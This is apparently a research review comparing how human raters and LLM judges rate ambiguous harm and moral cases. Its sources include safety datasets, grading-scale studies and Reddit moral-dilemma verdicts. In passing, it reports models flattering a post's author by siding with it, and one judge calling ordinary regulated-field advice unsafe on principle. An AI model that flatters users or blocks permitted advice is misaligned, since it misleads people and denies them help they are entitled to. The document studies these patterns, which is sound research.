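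On the smaller set, each rater answered 16 safety questions with "no", "yes" or "unsure". Any "yes" made the overall verdict "unsafe", and any "unsure" without a "yes" made it "unsure". Just over 60% of the verdicts were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and only 6% were "unsure". The form had no option for mild harm. When in-house experts rated the same conversations on a four-level scale, they put nearly 40% in the two middle levels, "debatable" and "moderate". The comparison is loose, because the experts rated whole conversations and the crowd rated only the chatbot's last reply. Even so, the shortage of middle verdicts may be due more to the form than to the raters.

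Averages can also hide differences between groups. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) describe a conversation in which the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe, 35 called it safe and 8 were unsure. Among White raters, 36% (9 of 25) called it unsafe, compared with 70% (16 of 23) of Black raters. Homan and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, and chance could produce a gap that wide in a few of 350 conversations. Their stronger evidence is a statistical model of about 100,000 ratings, in which ethnicity, gender and age influenced verdicts in combination, as did the severity of the conversation.

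Other analyses suggest that group differences explain only a little of the disagreement, and that knowing a rater's group is little help in predicting a single verdict. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports low agreement on DICES, with an alpha of 0.24, but only a weak link between ratings and demographics. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that most DICES conversations did not polarise raters, unlike many items in two datasets of toxic and hateful comments. In a study of AI-generated images, *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), women's harm scores averaged 1.08 on a scale from 0 to 4, and men's averaged 0.85. Yet the probability that a woman would give a higher score than a man was only 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference.

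### What makes a case ambiguous

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) lists examples that split its annotators almost evenly. The annotators were language models, so people might divide differently. The entropies are close to 1, the value for an even split. One vote from each of the five models in the main experiments couldn't produce a figure that high, since a 3–2 split gives 0.97, so the estimates must rest on more than one vote per model.

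Several examples come from BeaverTails, a public dataset of questions and chatbot replies. In one, a user asks how much it costs to bribe the referee of a girls' high school soccer match, and the reply gives a price range. In another, a user asks how much a drug mule earns, and the reply also gives a range. Both users want to know the going rate for a crime, but the label is "safe" for the first reply and "unsafe" for the second. A third user asks how to make a floor slippery, and the reply suggests water or floor wax. The label is "safe", although the answer could help a prankster as well as a dance teacher.

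The examples from WildGuardMix often involve a claimed good purpose. A self-described novelist asks how the US Department of Homeland Security protects critical infrastructure. The chatbot declines to give specifics but mentions general measures such as cameras and access controls, and the reply is labeled "safe". Another user asks for a story revealing the private life of Madonna's Pilates trainer. The chatbot refuses outright, but the reply is labeled "unsafe". That label seems to describe the request rather than the reply.

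Oesterling and colleagues attribute disagreement to misunderstood tasks, unclear policies and differences in values. Misunderstood tasks call for better rater training, unclear policies call for clearer rules, and differences in values call for a decision about whose views should count. They admit that unclear policies and differing values are often hard to tell apart, because clarifying a rule can mean choosing between values.

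Researchers investigating the disagreement in DICES trained a small set of readable rules to imitate each rater's verdicts, and compared these with rules that imitated the experts. Some raters had marked a harmless reply as unsafe because the user had behaved badly, although the task was to judge only the reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging a harmful remark, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question. The experts considered such replies safe, but the policy was unclear on both points. The method identifies which features of a conversation go with a verdict, but not the rater's reasons.

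### How middle verdicts leave the data

Most datasets give each item one label. In a survey of hate speech datasets, *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) counts 48 that use a majority vote, 27 that bring in more annotators and eight that settle disagreements in meetings. Under a majority vote, the lynching conversation is labelled "unsafe", and the label doesn't show that 35 people called it safe. A majority vote can also hide "unsafe" ratings. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups in DICES considered some replies unsafe that the overall majority had called safe.

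Some developers drop the contested items instead. The survey lists nine datasets built this way. How much data they lose depends on how strict the rule is. In one cyberbullying corpus, only 4.1% of comments had unanimous ratings, so requiring full agreement would discard almost everything. Even AIMS, which was designed to collect borderline prompts, lost 11.4% of its annotations, mostly because raters had flagged prompts for removal, for reasons that could include excessive ambiguity.

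*GuardianBench* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) drops cases because their risk is low rather than because raters disagree. It tests whether models that process both images and text can recognise when an ordinary household instruction would be dangerous in a particular room. For example, a lit candle may be fine on a coffee table but could start a fire on a windowsill near curtains. Experts score each hazardous instruction from 1 to 5 for both severity and likelihood, then multiply the two scores. Lu and colleagues label an instruction "unsafe" if the product is 9 or more and discard it otherwise. The "safe" examples are separate, harmless instructions written for the same scenes.

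They could have relabelled the low-risk hazards as safe, but they wanted the two labels to reflect a real difference in risk rather than "a noisy collapse of borderline cases". This is a good reason if every test item needs one correct answer, but the rule excludes 14 of the 25 possible combinations of scores. It excludes a severe but very unlikely injury (4 × 2 = 8) and a minor but likely spill (2 × 4 = 8). An unavoidable minor spill scores 10 and gets the same label as a probable house fire. A model could answer every question correctly without ever judging a small risk.

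When annotators re-rated part of GuardianBench, their agreement (kappa) was 0.83, compared with 0.55 in AIMS. GuardianBench's removal of borderline cases should make agreement easier, but the two tasks differ too much to attribute the whole gap to that filter.

Developers can also keep contested items and count the middle label as either safe or unsafe. NVIDIA's Aegis datasets have a "Needs Caution" label, which appears 3,461 times in the first version, *AEGIS* (2024). In the second, *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), it is the majority label for 3,840 of 29,048 human-labelled examples, or 13%. The instructions tell annotators to choose it when they are unsure whether a text is toxic or don't have enough context to decide. Ghosh and colleagues wanted to leave the final decision to whoever uses the data, since dark humour might be acceptable in a gaming chatbot but not in a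 business product. They counted "Needs Caution" as safe in all their reported experiments.

| Treatment of "Needs Caution" | Safe examples | Unsafe examples | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as safe | 14,036 | 15,012 | 52% |
| Counted as unsafe | 10,196 | 18,852 | 65% |

With the first treatment, annotators had recommended caution for 27% of the "safe" examples. A classifier trained on these labels gets the same target for those examples as for clearly harmless text. The gaming example also doesn't quite match the instructions, because it concerns tolerance for mild harm, whereas the annotators used the label to express doubt. A dark joke and a sentence with missing context may therefore share a label, and merging that label into another moves both.

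For the first version of Aegis, NVIDIA trained one "permissive" classifier that counted the "Needs Caution" label as safe and two "defensive" ones that counted it as unsafe. According to *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (2024), evaluations always count it as unsafe. A permissive classifier that had learned its training labels perfectly would therefore get every test item with this label wrong.

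### Rubrics and opinions

Whether a single label makes sense depends on what the developer asked the raters to do. In rubric-based annotation, raters apply a written standard whether or not they agree with it, while in opinion-based annotation they give their own view. *Web(er) of Hate* calls these approaches prescriptive and descriptive, and treats a single label as appropriate for the first but counterproductive for the second.

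If the raters of the harassment reply had received a rule exempting replies to a harasser, a vote for "block" would suggest that the rater had misread the rule or the rule was unclear. If the developer had instead asked the raters for their own opinions, the 3–3–4 split would be the result the developer wanted.

One dataset of AI-generated images uses both approaches. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) reports that expert raters followed prescribed guidelines and scored each image 0 or 1, while crowd raters scored from 0 to 4 according to their own perceptions, so only the crowd raters could give a middle score. The dataset's designers could have given the experts a graded scale too, since rubrics can have levels. GuardianBench, for example, defines a severity of 2 as a minor nuisance and 5 as a threat to life.

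Many projects combine the approaches. The AIMS raters received a list of harm categories but had to decide for themselves what counted as uncertain. The Aegis instructions define categories and also suggest that annotators consider whether a text makes them uncomfortable. With mixed instructions like these, the votes alone can't show whether a dissenting rater misread the rules or held a different opinion.

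### Is the disagreement only noise?

If raters disagreed only through carelessness, majority voting would remove little besides errors. Some disagreement clearly is careless, and Aroyo and colleagues removed 32 raters from the two parts of DICES for low-quality work. They say that separating sincere differences from rater error needs further research. Their scoring rule also magnifies small mistakes. If a rater wrongly answered "yes" to 2% of questions, independently each time, 28% of safe conversations would be scored "unsafe" after 16 questions.

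Raters disagree most in the middle of the scale, but that doesn't show whether the cause is random error or stable differences of opinion. In the model that Cheng and colleagues analysed, everyone applies the same rule with some random error, and the votes still divide most evenly near the boundary. The weak demographic effects don't settle the question either. Li and colleagues found that personal traits explained 2.3% of the variation in their ratings, or 6.9% when they included combinations of traits, while features of the prompts explained 27%. Some of the rest could come from random error or from stable personal opinions that have little to do with the traits on a questionnaire.

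In DICES, the majority verdict of 104 people differed from the expert label on 34% of conversations, although a majority of that many people should contain little random error. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" on 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened on only 4%. Stray "yes" answers or mistakenly judging the user's behaviour would have made the crowd stricter than the experts. The crowd was more lenient, which suggests that it applied a different standard.

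So noise explains only part of the disagreement. A more direct test would be to give the same people the same cases again some weeks later. Raters who were guessing would change their answers more often than raters with settled opinions.

### From labels to model behaviour

Annotation records can show what a classifier had the chance to learn. If a developer counted every "Needs Caution" example as safe, a classifier that scores such texts near 0 for harm is doing what it was trained to do. The records can also show whether a middle verdict would be reasonable, as it would be for the lynching conversation.

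But we can't tell from the records how a model will use the labels, and an LLM judge may never have been trained on the dataset. One-sided verdicts can also occur without contested labels. GuardianBench contains no low-risk hazards, yet the 13 models in Lu and colleagues' main comparison gave the same verdict to the safe and the dangerous instruction in an average of 70% of pairs, usually approving both.

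These datasets also make it hard to measure the effect of a mitigating circumstance, because they rarely pair a case with a copy that differs only in that circumstance. A researcher can't tell, for example, how much a novelist's stated purpose changed the verdict. Reddit verdicts are somewhat closer to everyday moral judgment, because users judge conflicts in which people often have reasons for what they did.

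## How LLM judges spread their ratings on graded scales

Human raters often disagree about mixed cases, and many datasets drop or merge the middle labels. LLM judges may still use the middle of a scale, because they are trained on far more text than harm datasets contain. Researchers can check whether they do by having people and models rate the same items on the same scale.

### Harmfulness ratings from 23 models

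In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) made the most extensive comparison of this kind on harm. They had 23 language models write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages, each with one fixed fact about the main character, such as a high income. They looked for traits that appeared at least twice as often in stories with a given fact as in the stories overall. They found 1,580 such associations, some harmless (old characters being retired) and others familiar stereotypes (rich characters being Jewish).

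A panel of 247 people in the UK and the same 23 models then rated whether each association reinforces a harmful stereotype, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). An average of about eight people rated each association.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of 1 | about 14% | about 14% |
| Ratings of 5 | 5.2% | 1.7% |
| Spread of the associations' average ratings (standard deviation) | 0.59 | 0.76 |
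| Typical disagreement about one association (standard deviation) | 1.00 | 0.61 |

The models avoid the top of the scale, yet their averages are spread more widely than people's. An invented example with two associations and four raters on each side shows how both can be true:

| | Milder association | Worse association | Gap between averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1, 2, 2, 4 (average 2.25) | 2, 3, 4, 5 (average 3.5) | 1.25 |
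| Models | 1, 2, 2, 2 (average 1.75) | 4, 4, 4, 4 (average 4) | 2.25 |

The models agree that the second association is worse, though they never use 5. People use the whole scale but disagree about each association, so their high and low ratings cancel out and both averages are near the middle.

The variance of all the ratings is the variance of the associations' averages plus the average variance within an association. With the real figures, that is roughly 0.59² + 1.00² = 1.35 for people and 0.76² + 0.61² = 0.95 for models. The models' ratings vary less overall, but differences between associations account for about 61% of their variation and only 26% of people's. These percentages understate the contrast, because an average of eight ratings is noisy and the noise spreads the human averages out.

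The models mostly gave 4s in place of the missing 5s. Le Jeune and colleagues count an association as harmful if people's median rating is at least 4, so a 4 and a 5 lead to the same decision. The shortage of 5s would matter more to an operator who blocked only at 5.

Agreement among the models isn't proof that they are right. Their average rating correlates with people's at 0.64, and individual models manage between 0.46 and 0.59. Models from different providers also share biases. They underrate the harm of stereotypes about age, religion, income and immigration status, and overrate it for gender. (The human panel was 90% White and entirely British, so another panel might move these gaps.)

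Some studies report much higher correlations. In *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images, three LLM judges rated risk from 1 to 3, and their ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.949 or more. But those figures measure how well the judges rank whole systems, and averaging over many outputs hides errors on single cases. Correlation also doesn't measure compression. If a judge moved every rating halfway to the midpoint, the new ratings would still correlate perfectly with the original ones.

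### Evidence of central tendency

The most direct test of central tendency comes from medicine. In the Clock Drawing Test, a patient draws a clock face showing ten past eleven, and a clinician scores the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) gave 597 scored drawings to GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. They chose about 100 drawings for each score, so a judge couldn't do well by guessing the most common score.

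GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that the clinician scored 0. Of the 100 that the clinician scored 5, it gave 60 a 4 and only 22 a 5. It was still within one point of the clinician's score 92% of the time, so a developer who checked only that figure would have missed how often it gave 1s instead of 0s and 4s instead of 5s.

Errors at the ends of a scale can only go inwards, so even random mistakes would look a little like central tendency. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with an image model trained on clock drawings. GPT-5 made errors towards the centre on 34.0% of drawings, against 25.6% for the trained model. GPT-5 also gave 26 drawings a 5 when they deserved a 4, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that it can use the top score but withholds it from drawings that deserve it. A simpler reading is that GPT-5 can barely tell a 4 from a 5. A judge in that position may choose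 the less extreme score, much as predicting the average minimises squared error when a model can't tell its cases apart.

The results with examples fit the simpler reading fairly well. When the prompt included 30 scored drawings, five for each level, GPT-5 recognised 52% of the 5s, compared with 22% without them. It improved much less at the bottom of the scale, from 35% to 41%. Zhang and colleagues also suspected that medical language was making the models cautious, so they removed it from the prompt. Accuracy on the 5s then fell to 5%.

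A one-point shift in a score often doesn't change the decision. The study treats a score of 3 or below as a sign of impairment, so scoring a 0 as a 1 or a 5 as a 4 makes no difference. Larger shifts can move a drawing across that cutoff. GPT-5 scored 81% of the drawings that deserved a 4 or 5 above the cutoff, but GPT-5.4 did so for only 45%, Claude 4 Sonnet for 31% and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 28%. A judge that avoids the ends of a scale can therefore still push many cases into the same action.

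A slope below 1 between two sets of ratings is weaker evidence of compression than it seems, though researchers often look for it. Any two imperfectly correlated sets with similar spreads will have a slope below 1, whichever set is plotted against the other. In *StereoTales*, the correlation and the two spreads imply that the models' average rating rises by about 0.82 for each extra point in people's average, which makes the models look compressed. They also imply that people's average rises by only about 0.50 for each extra point in the models' average, which makes people look compressed.

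The same caution applies to *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), in which human raters' bias scores rose with an LLM judge's but over a narrower range. The raters disagreed about individual questions by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, which is enough to pull averages towards the middle. In the clock study, the trained image model is a fairer comparison for GPT-5, whose slope was only 0.049 lower than that model's (95% interval 0.002 to 0.096).

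### Judges that share a standard

In the clock study the models erred inwards from both ends. Judges can also shift a whole scale in one direction. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with Jev, a model that returns probabilities over a fixed set of answers and writes no text. The judges rated essays, chatbot replies and dialogues for quality rather than harm. Seven of the nine sets of items, or panels, used ordered levels. On all seven, the four judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels:

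| Panel | Agreement between judges | Agreement with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Essays by English learners (ELLIPSE) | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Single dialogue turns (FED-Turn) | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Whole dialogues (FED-Dialogue) | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Long answers to questions (LFQA) | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Replies in fact-based chats (USR-TC) | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Replies in personal chats (USR-PC) | 0.61 | 0.50 |

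The figures are weighted kappas. People also disagree with one another, so low agreement with the labels doesn't mean the judges did worse than people. On the single dialogue turns, a human rater's agreement with the other raters was 0.36, slightly below the judges' 0.39. Among the six panels that allow this comparison, the judges trailed human raters clearly on the learner essays and slightly on the personal chats.

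The gap between the judges' ratings and the final labels is largest for the essays. Two trained raters scored each essay from 1 to 5 on six traits, such as grammar and vocabulary. The final labels put 36.3% of cases at levels 4 and 5, but none of the five judges, which include Jev twice because it was asked the question in two ways, put more than 4.2% there. Part of the gap comes from rounding, because the label took the higher score when the two raters gave neighbouring ones. Only 25.4% of the individual ratings were 4 or 5.

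The judges avoided the top of the scale but not the bottom, whereas a central tendency would mean avoiding both. Human raters used level 1 in 11 of 3,096 ratings, while each judge used it in 30 to 376 of about 1,550. On grammar, Luna put 192 of the 258 essays at level 1. Moving every judge's ratings up by one level raises the five judges' exact accuracy from 13–30% to 47–60%, compared with 51% for a single human rater. Most of the error is therefore a shift toward lower ratings, although the judges also separate good essays from bad ones less sharply than the labels do.

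Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters had knowledge missing from the rubric. The grammar levels differ mainly in words such as "many", "some" and "minimal", which the raters had learned to apply to teenagers who were still learning English. The rubric the judges read described the top level as native-like ability. If this is right, a harm judge could make a similar mistake with a phrase like "serious insult". Moderators who read thousands of insults a week have a sense of what is serious on their platform that a rubric may not convey.

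The explanation came after the results, and no experiment has tested it. Rao and Callison-Burch say that a reluctance to give top levels, or habits shared through training data, could also contribute. Not every model behaves this way. Perplexity's Decider, a second model of Jev's type, put 10.7% of cases at levels 4 and 5, and its better version matched the labels about as often as a human rater. Written reasoning can change how widely a judge spreads its ratings, but setting the LLM judges to high reasoning effort did not change the overall pattern.

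When Jev was most confident and wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. So when three judges on an operator's panel agree on a mixed case, they may all be misreading the rubric in the same way.

### Choosing a scale

Developers can choose how many levels a scale has, and the evidence on how many work best is mixed. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 12 graduate students and six models to rate 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls when one side rates consistently higher or uses a narrower range. The table compares the students' average with the models' average. ToxiGen contains machine-written statements about social groups, some of them hateful, and MoralChoice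 contains moral dilemmas.

| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six benchmarks | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| ToxiGen | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| MoralChoice | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |

The 0–5 scale did only slightly better than the others, and each benchmark contributed just 25 items. The choice of model mattered more. On the 0–5 scale, agreement with people ranged from 0.596 for Mistral 7B to 0.816 for GPT-4o. Raters could give fractions on every scale, such as 3.7 on the 0–5 scale, so the experiment tests the range of numbers and can't show whether six labels work better than three or a hundred.

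Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found that LLM judges did slightly better with finer scales. They combined ten models, three prompts and four scales into 120 judge designs, and tested each on the sentiment of 501 sentences and the toxicity of 521 others. Ten people rated each sentence in the sentiment set and 15 rated each sentence in the toxicity set, from 1 to 7. When all ratings were converted to the 1–7 scale, judges that used 0–1 or 0–100 were off by 0.44 points on a typical sentence, and judges that used 1–7 or −3 to 3 were off by 0.55.

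Much of the problem with toxicity ratings came from the −3 to 3 scale, which made judges overrate toxicity by 0.31 points on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think judges read zero as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint between harmless and extremely toxic. A 0 given to an ordinary sentence then becomes a rating of moderately toxic after conversion. Longer prompts that explained the numbers reduced the problem. Changing only the scale moved one design's average by 0.93 points, but when the −3 to 3 scale was excluded, changing the scale moved the average toxicity rating by only about 0.07 points.

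One study's results favour a 0–5 scale and the other's favour 0–1 and 0–100, but neither study isolates the effect of the number of labels. Both suggest that the meaning a judge attaches to the numbers matters at least as much as how many there are.

The toxicity ratings also provide little evidence about the ends of the scale. Vaugrante and Hagendorff removed the most toxic sentences to protect the raters, and no remaining sentence had an average rating of 7. Their main measure is the average difference from people's ratings, which would be close to zero for a judge that overrated mild sentences and underrated severe ones equally. The judges' average deviation was only 0.11 points across both tasks, but the typical error on a single sentence is several times larger.

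### The case for two-way questions

A developer who distrusts graded ratings can simply ask whether a text is harmful. The best support for this comes from search engines. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, asked four small open models whether passages were relevant to a search query, once as a yes-or-no question and once on a scale from 0 (non-relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). These are the kappas with human assessors on two standard test sets:

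| Model | 2019 set: two-way | 2019 set: graded | 2020 set: two-way | 2020 set: graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

On the graded scale, the models rated between 45% and 67% of passages higher than people did. They rarely rated an irrelevant passage as perfect, but often gave it a 1 or a 2. When a graded rating wrongly classed a passage as relevant, the average probability of the chosen label was between 0.87 and 0.99, about as high as for correct ratings, so a developer couldn't use that probability to find the doubtful cases. Yu and colleagues suggest that LLMs may be better suited to coarse judgements.

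The comparison is too harsh on the graded scale because unweighted kappa treats a rating that is off by one grade the same as one that is far off. When Yu and colleagues merged the graded ratings into two classes, the models overrated fewer passages than when they answered yes or no directly. This favours asking for a grade and merging later, but the merged classes counted slightly relevant passages as irrelevant, and models answering yes or no may have used a different cutoff.

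A two-way answer also discards information that the operator may need. In the harassment case, a judge that answers "harmful" gives the vicious reply and the death threat the same verdict, and no threshold can separate them afterwards. The developer can recover the middle category by asking two questions, whether the message needs any action and whether the platform should block it. A "yes" followed by a "no" means "warn". The trained image model in the clock study used five yes-or-no thresholds in the same way to produce its six scores. But it learned those thresholds from thousands of scored drawings, and an LLM judge might answer the two questions inconsistently.

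Judges can lean in one direction on yes-or-no questions, too, and accuracy alone does not show which way they push doubtful cases. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had judges decide whether 600 answers to difficult exam questions were correct, given the official answer. The judges averaged 96.5% accuracy. On items where nearly all the judge designs agreed, all of Gemini 3.7 Flash's remaining errors were wrong approvals, and all of GPT-5.5's were wrong rejections. More detailed prompts made judges stricter without changing their accuracy much.

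### Regulated advice and overt violence

Judges' reliability also depends on the kind of harm. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) compared six judges on requests involving violence, crime and similar harms, and on requests for advice or decisions in regulated areas, such as estimating someone's credit score or assessing a job applicant. The requests in regulated areas are closer to mixed cases, because the answer may be useful to the person asking and also wrong or unfair.

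GPT-4o-mini answered all the requests, and the judges decided whether each answer was safe. Agreement between the judges, measured by alpha, was 0.60 on the violent requests in English. On regulated advice it was −0.04, slightly worse than chance, even though pairs of judges gave the same verdict 74% of the time. Because most verdicts were "safe", much of that agreement could be chance. Unlike the other judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give advice in regulated fields. This disagreement is about policy, so a written rule could settle it.

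The violent requests were also an easier test because GPT-4o-mini mostly refused them, and judges have little to disagree about when the answer is a refusal. The study had no human labels, so it measures consistency and can't show which judge was right. Still, the verdicts on advice were unreliable even though every judge answered a plain yes-or-no question.

In a separate test, Vishnubhotla and colleagues asked the judges to label the requests themselves as safe, unsafe or "dual-use", a middle label for requests that could serve good or bad ends. On regulated advice, Gemma-3-27B chose "dual-use" for 59% of requests and Claude Haiku 4.5 for 14%, with the other four judges in between. On violence, however, Gemma used it least, for 6% of requests, and Llama-3.3-70B used it most, for 35%. The judges all had the same definitions, so the differences seem to come from how each one interprets the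 middle label.

### Which of the four failures appear

LLM judges don't always avoid the middle label. The models in *StereoTales* turned 5s into 4s, the small search models gave too many 1s and 2s, and all six safety judges used "dual-use". Central tendency has better support, but it isn't universal either. It appeared at both ends of the scale in the clock study but only at the top in *StereoTales*, and on the learner essays most judges used the lowest level far more than people did.

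The search study supports the separate worry that judges' scores are polarised. Its models gave middle labels with probabilities near 1, so ratings that looked moderate came with almost no doubt. On the learner essays, by contrast, Jev's confidence was between 0.25 and 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 87% of its verdicts, although that confidence didn't help identify which verdicts were wrong. Most of the other studies recorded only the rating, not how sure the judge was.

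None of the studies traced a judge's ratings back to its training labels, so they can't show whether majority voting or merged labels caused any of these patterns. The studies also didn't test whether judges respond to mitigating circumstances by adding or removing one while keeping the rest of the case fixed.

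## Comparisons of moral verdicts by models and people

Quarrels between relatives, partners and colleagues are often mixed cases, because the person who caused the harm usually had some reason for it. People describe such quarrels on the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole" and ask strangers who was in the wrong. The forum has about 2.8 million weekly visitors, according to *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026). Researchers use its archive to compare models' verdicts with those of dozens of people on the same case.

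### The five verdicts

Each commenter gives one of five labels, and the comment with the highest score (upvotes minus downvotes) sets the official verdict. If the person who insulted a harasser posted the story, the labels would mean:

| Verdict | Forum label | Meaning in the harassment case |
|---|---|---|
| Author at fault | YTA | The insult was wrong and the harasser is not to blame |
| Author not at fault | NTA | The harasser is to blame and the insult was justified |
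| Everyone at fault | ESH | The harassment and the insult were both wrong |
| No one at fault | NAH | Both people acted reasonably |
| More information needed | INFO | The story leaves out something that would decide the matter |

"Everyone at fault" is the closest to a middle verdict on a provoked harm, because it blames both the author and the other person. It doesn't give degrees, so it covers both a mild retort and a brutal one. "No one at fault" suits accidents and clashes between reasonable wishes, where someone is hurt but nobody deserves blame. "More information needed" expresses doubt about the facts rather than moderate blame, so the five labels don't form a single scale from innocent to guilty.

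Researchers often reduce the verdict labels to two. Chen and colleagues count "everyone at fault" as "author at fault", and "no one at fault" as "author not at fault". A provoked insult then gets the same label as an unprovoked one. Merging does make the labels more reliable. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), two people classified models' free-text advice, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.57 with five labels and 0.76 with two. Many of their disagreements were about whether a reply blamed only the author or everyone, the distinction that matters most for provocation.

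### How often models share the blame

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, gave seven models, all now old, 10,826 posts and the forum's own definitions of the labels. The last column combines "everyone at fault", "no one at fault" and "more information needed".

| | Author not at fault | Author at fault | Other three labels |
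|---|---|---|---|
| Forum's official verdicts | 76% | 17% | about 7% |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 88% | 7% | 5% |
| Claude Haiku | 87% | 8% | 5% |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 13% | 12% |
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 31% | 13% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1% | 79% | 20% |
| Gemma 7B | 61% | 15% | 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 8% | 6% | 86% |

The two shared verdicts account for most of the differences in the last column. Mistral chose "no one at fault" for 39.4% of posts and "everyone at fault" for 35.5%. Gemma chose "everyone" for 24.4% and never chose "no one", while Llama 2 chose "no one" for 15.1% and "everyone" for 5.1%. GPT-3.5 chose "everyone" for 10.5% and "no one" for 0.5%. The paper prints 0.06% and 0.05% for GPT-4, but these are probably misprints for 6% and 5%, since GPT-4's other figures leave 12% of posts unaccounted for.

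Five of the seven models used the three less common labels more often than those labels appeared in the forum's official verdicts. People who feel wronged are more likely to post than people who have plainly behaved badly, which partly explains why the forum so often clears the person who posted. The official verdict also comes from a single comment, so it hides disagreement much as a majority vote does.

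Mistral often used the middle labels, but its agreement with the official verdicts was far worse than chance (Krippendorff's alpha of −0.52). Much of its apparent moderation may come from avoiding a rude word. Its explanations were often about whether anyone deserved to be called an "asshole", which forum members use as shorthand for being at fault.

In a preliminary reading of the explanations, Sachdeva and van Nuenen noticed that some models often blamed authors who had retaliated against someone who had wronged them. The person answering a harasser is in that position. They didn't measure the pattern, so it's only a lead for further research.

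When more of the seven models chose "author at fault" for a post, a larger share of commenters chose it too, and the same was true of "author not at fault". A group of models can therefore partly reflect disagreement among people, even if each model gives a single firm verdict.

### Matching the split

A model could instead try to predict how opinion divides. In 2021, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi built the Scruples dataset from the same forum in an early attempt to have models do this. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2025) tested whether general language models reproduce the split without special training.

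The researchers collected 22,451 posts from July to December 2024, with 684,360 direct replies. They kept only replies that said "author at fault" or "author not at fault", which made up 98.6% of the verdicts, and relabelled these "unacceptable" and "acceptable". This excluded few middle verdicts, but the models also had to choose between these two labels, so they could not answer that both sides were at fault.

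GPT-4o-mini then rewrote each post as a neutral story, and Russo and colleagues discarded any story that it still recognised as coming from the forum in at least one of three checks. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, about 32 per dilemma. The rewriting was meant to stop models from repeating memorised verdicts. It also reduced flattery, according to the version of the study published in 2026. On the original posts, models matched commenters well when over 90% sided with the post's author, but much worse when over 90% were against the author. After the rewriting, they matched commenters about equally well in both cases.

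For each dilemma, Russo and colleagues asked a model for a verdict as many times as there were human judgments, then compared the shares of "acceptable" answers. For example, if 55% of the human judgments and 90% of the model's answers were "acceptable", the gap was 35 percentage points. The gap averaged about 25 points across all dilemmas for the GPT models and 28 for the Claude models. Pooling answers from all the models reduced the average gap to 22 points.

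The models matched people closely when at least 90% of commenters agreed. On the most divided dilemmas, the gap between models and people rose to about 34 points for the GPT models and 30 for the pool. When people split between 50–50 and 60–40, a model that always gave the same verdict would differ from the human split by 40 to 60 points, so the GPT models were closer to a fixed answer than to the human split. Even the best models often settled on one verdict for these dilemmas, usually "acceptable".

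Near-certain answers are enough to produce that pattern, even if a model has no special difficulty with divided cases. If a model always gave the majority's verdict, its answers would differ from people's by at most 10 percentage points where 90% of people agreed, and by about 45 where 55% did.

Some of the models' certainty came from their temperature setting, which controls how much chance enters the choice of answer. At zero, a model nearly always gives its most probable answer, and at one, it draws answers in proportion to their probabilities. Raising the temperature from zero to one reduced Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average gap from 41 points to 29 and GPT-4o-mini's from 34 to 25, so most of the gap remained.

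### Sampling people's values

Russo and colleagues tried to close the gap with a prompting method called Dynamic Moral Profiling. They first extracted the moral values that people and models mentioned in their explanations and grouped them into 60 categories, such as autonomy, loyalty and child welfare. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten.

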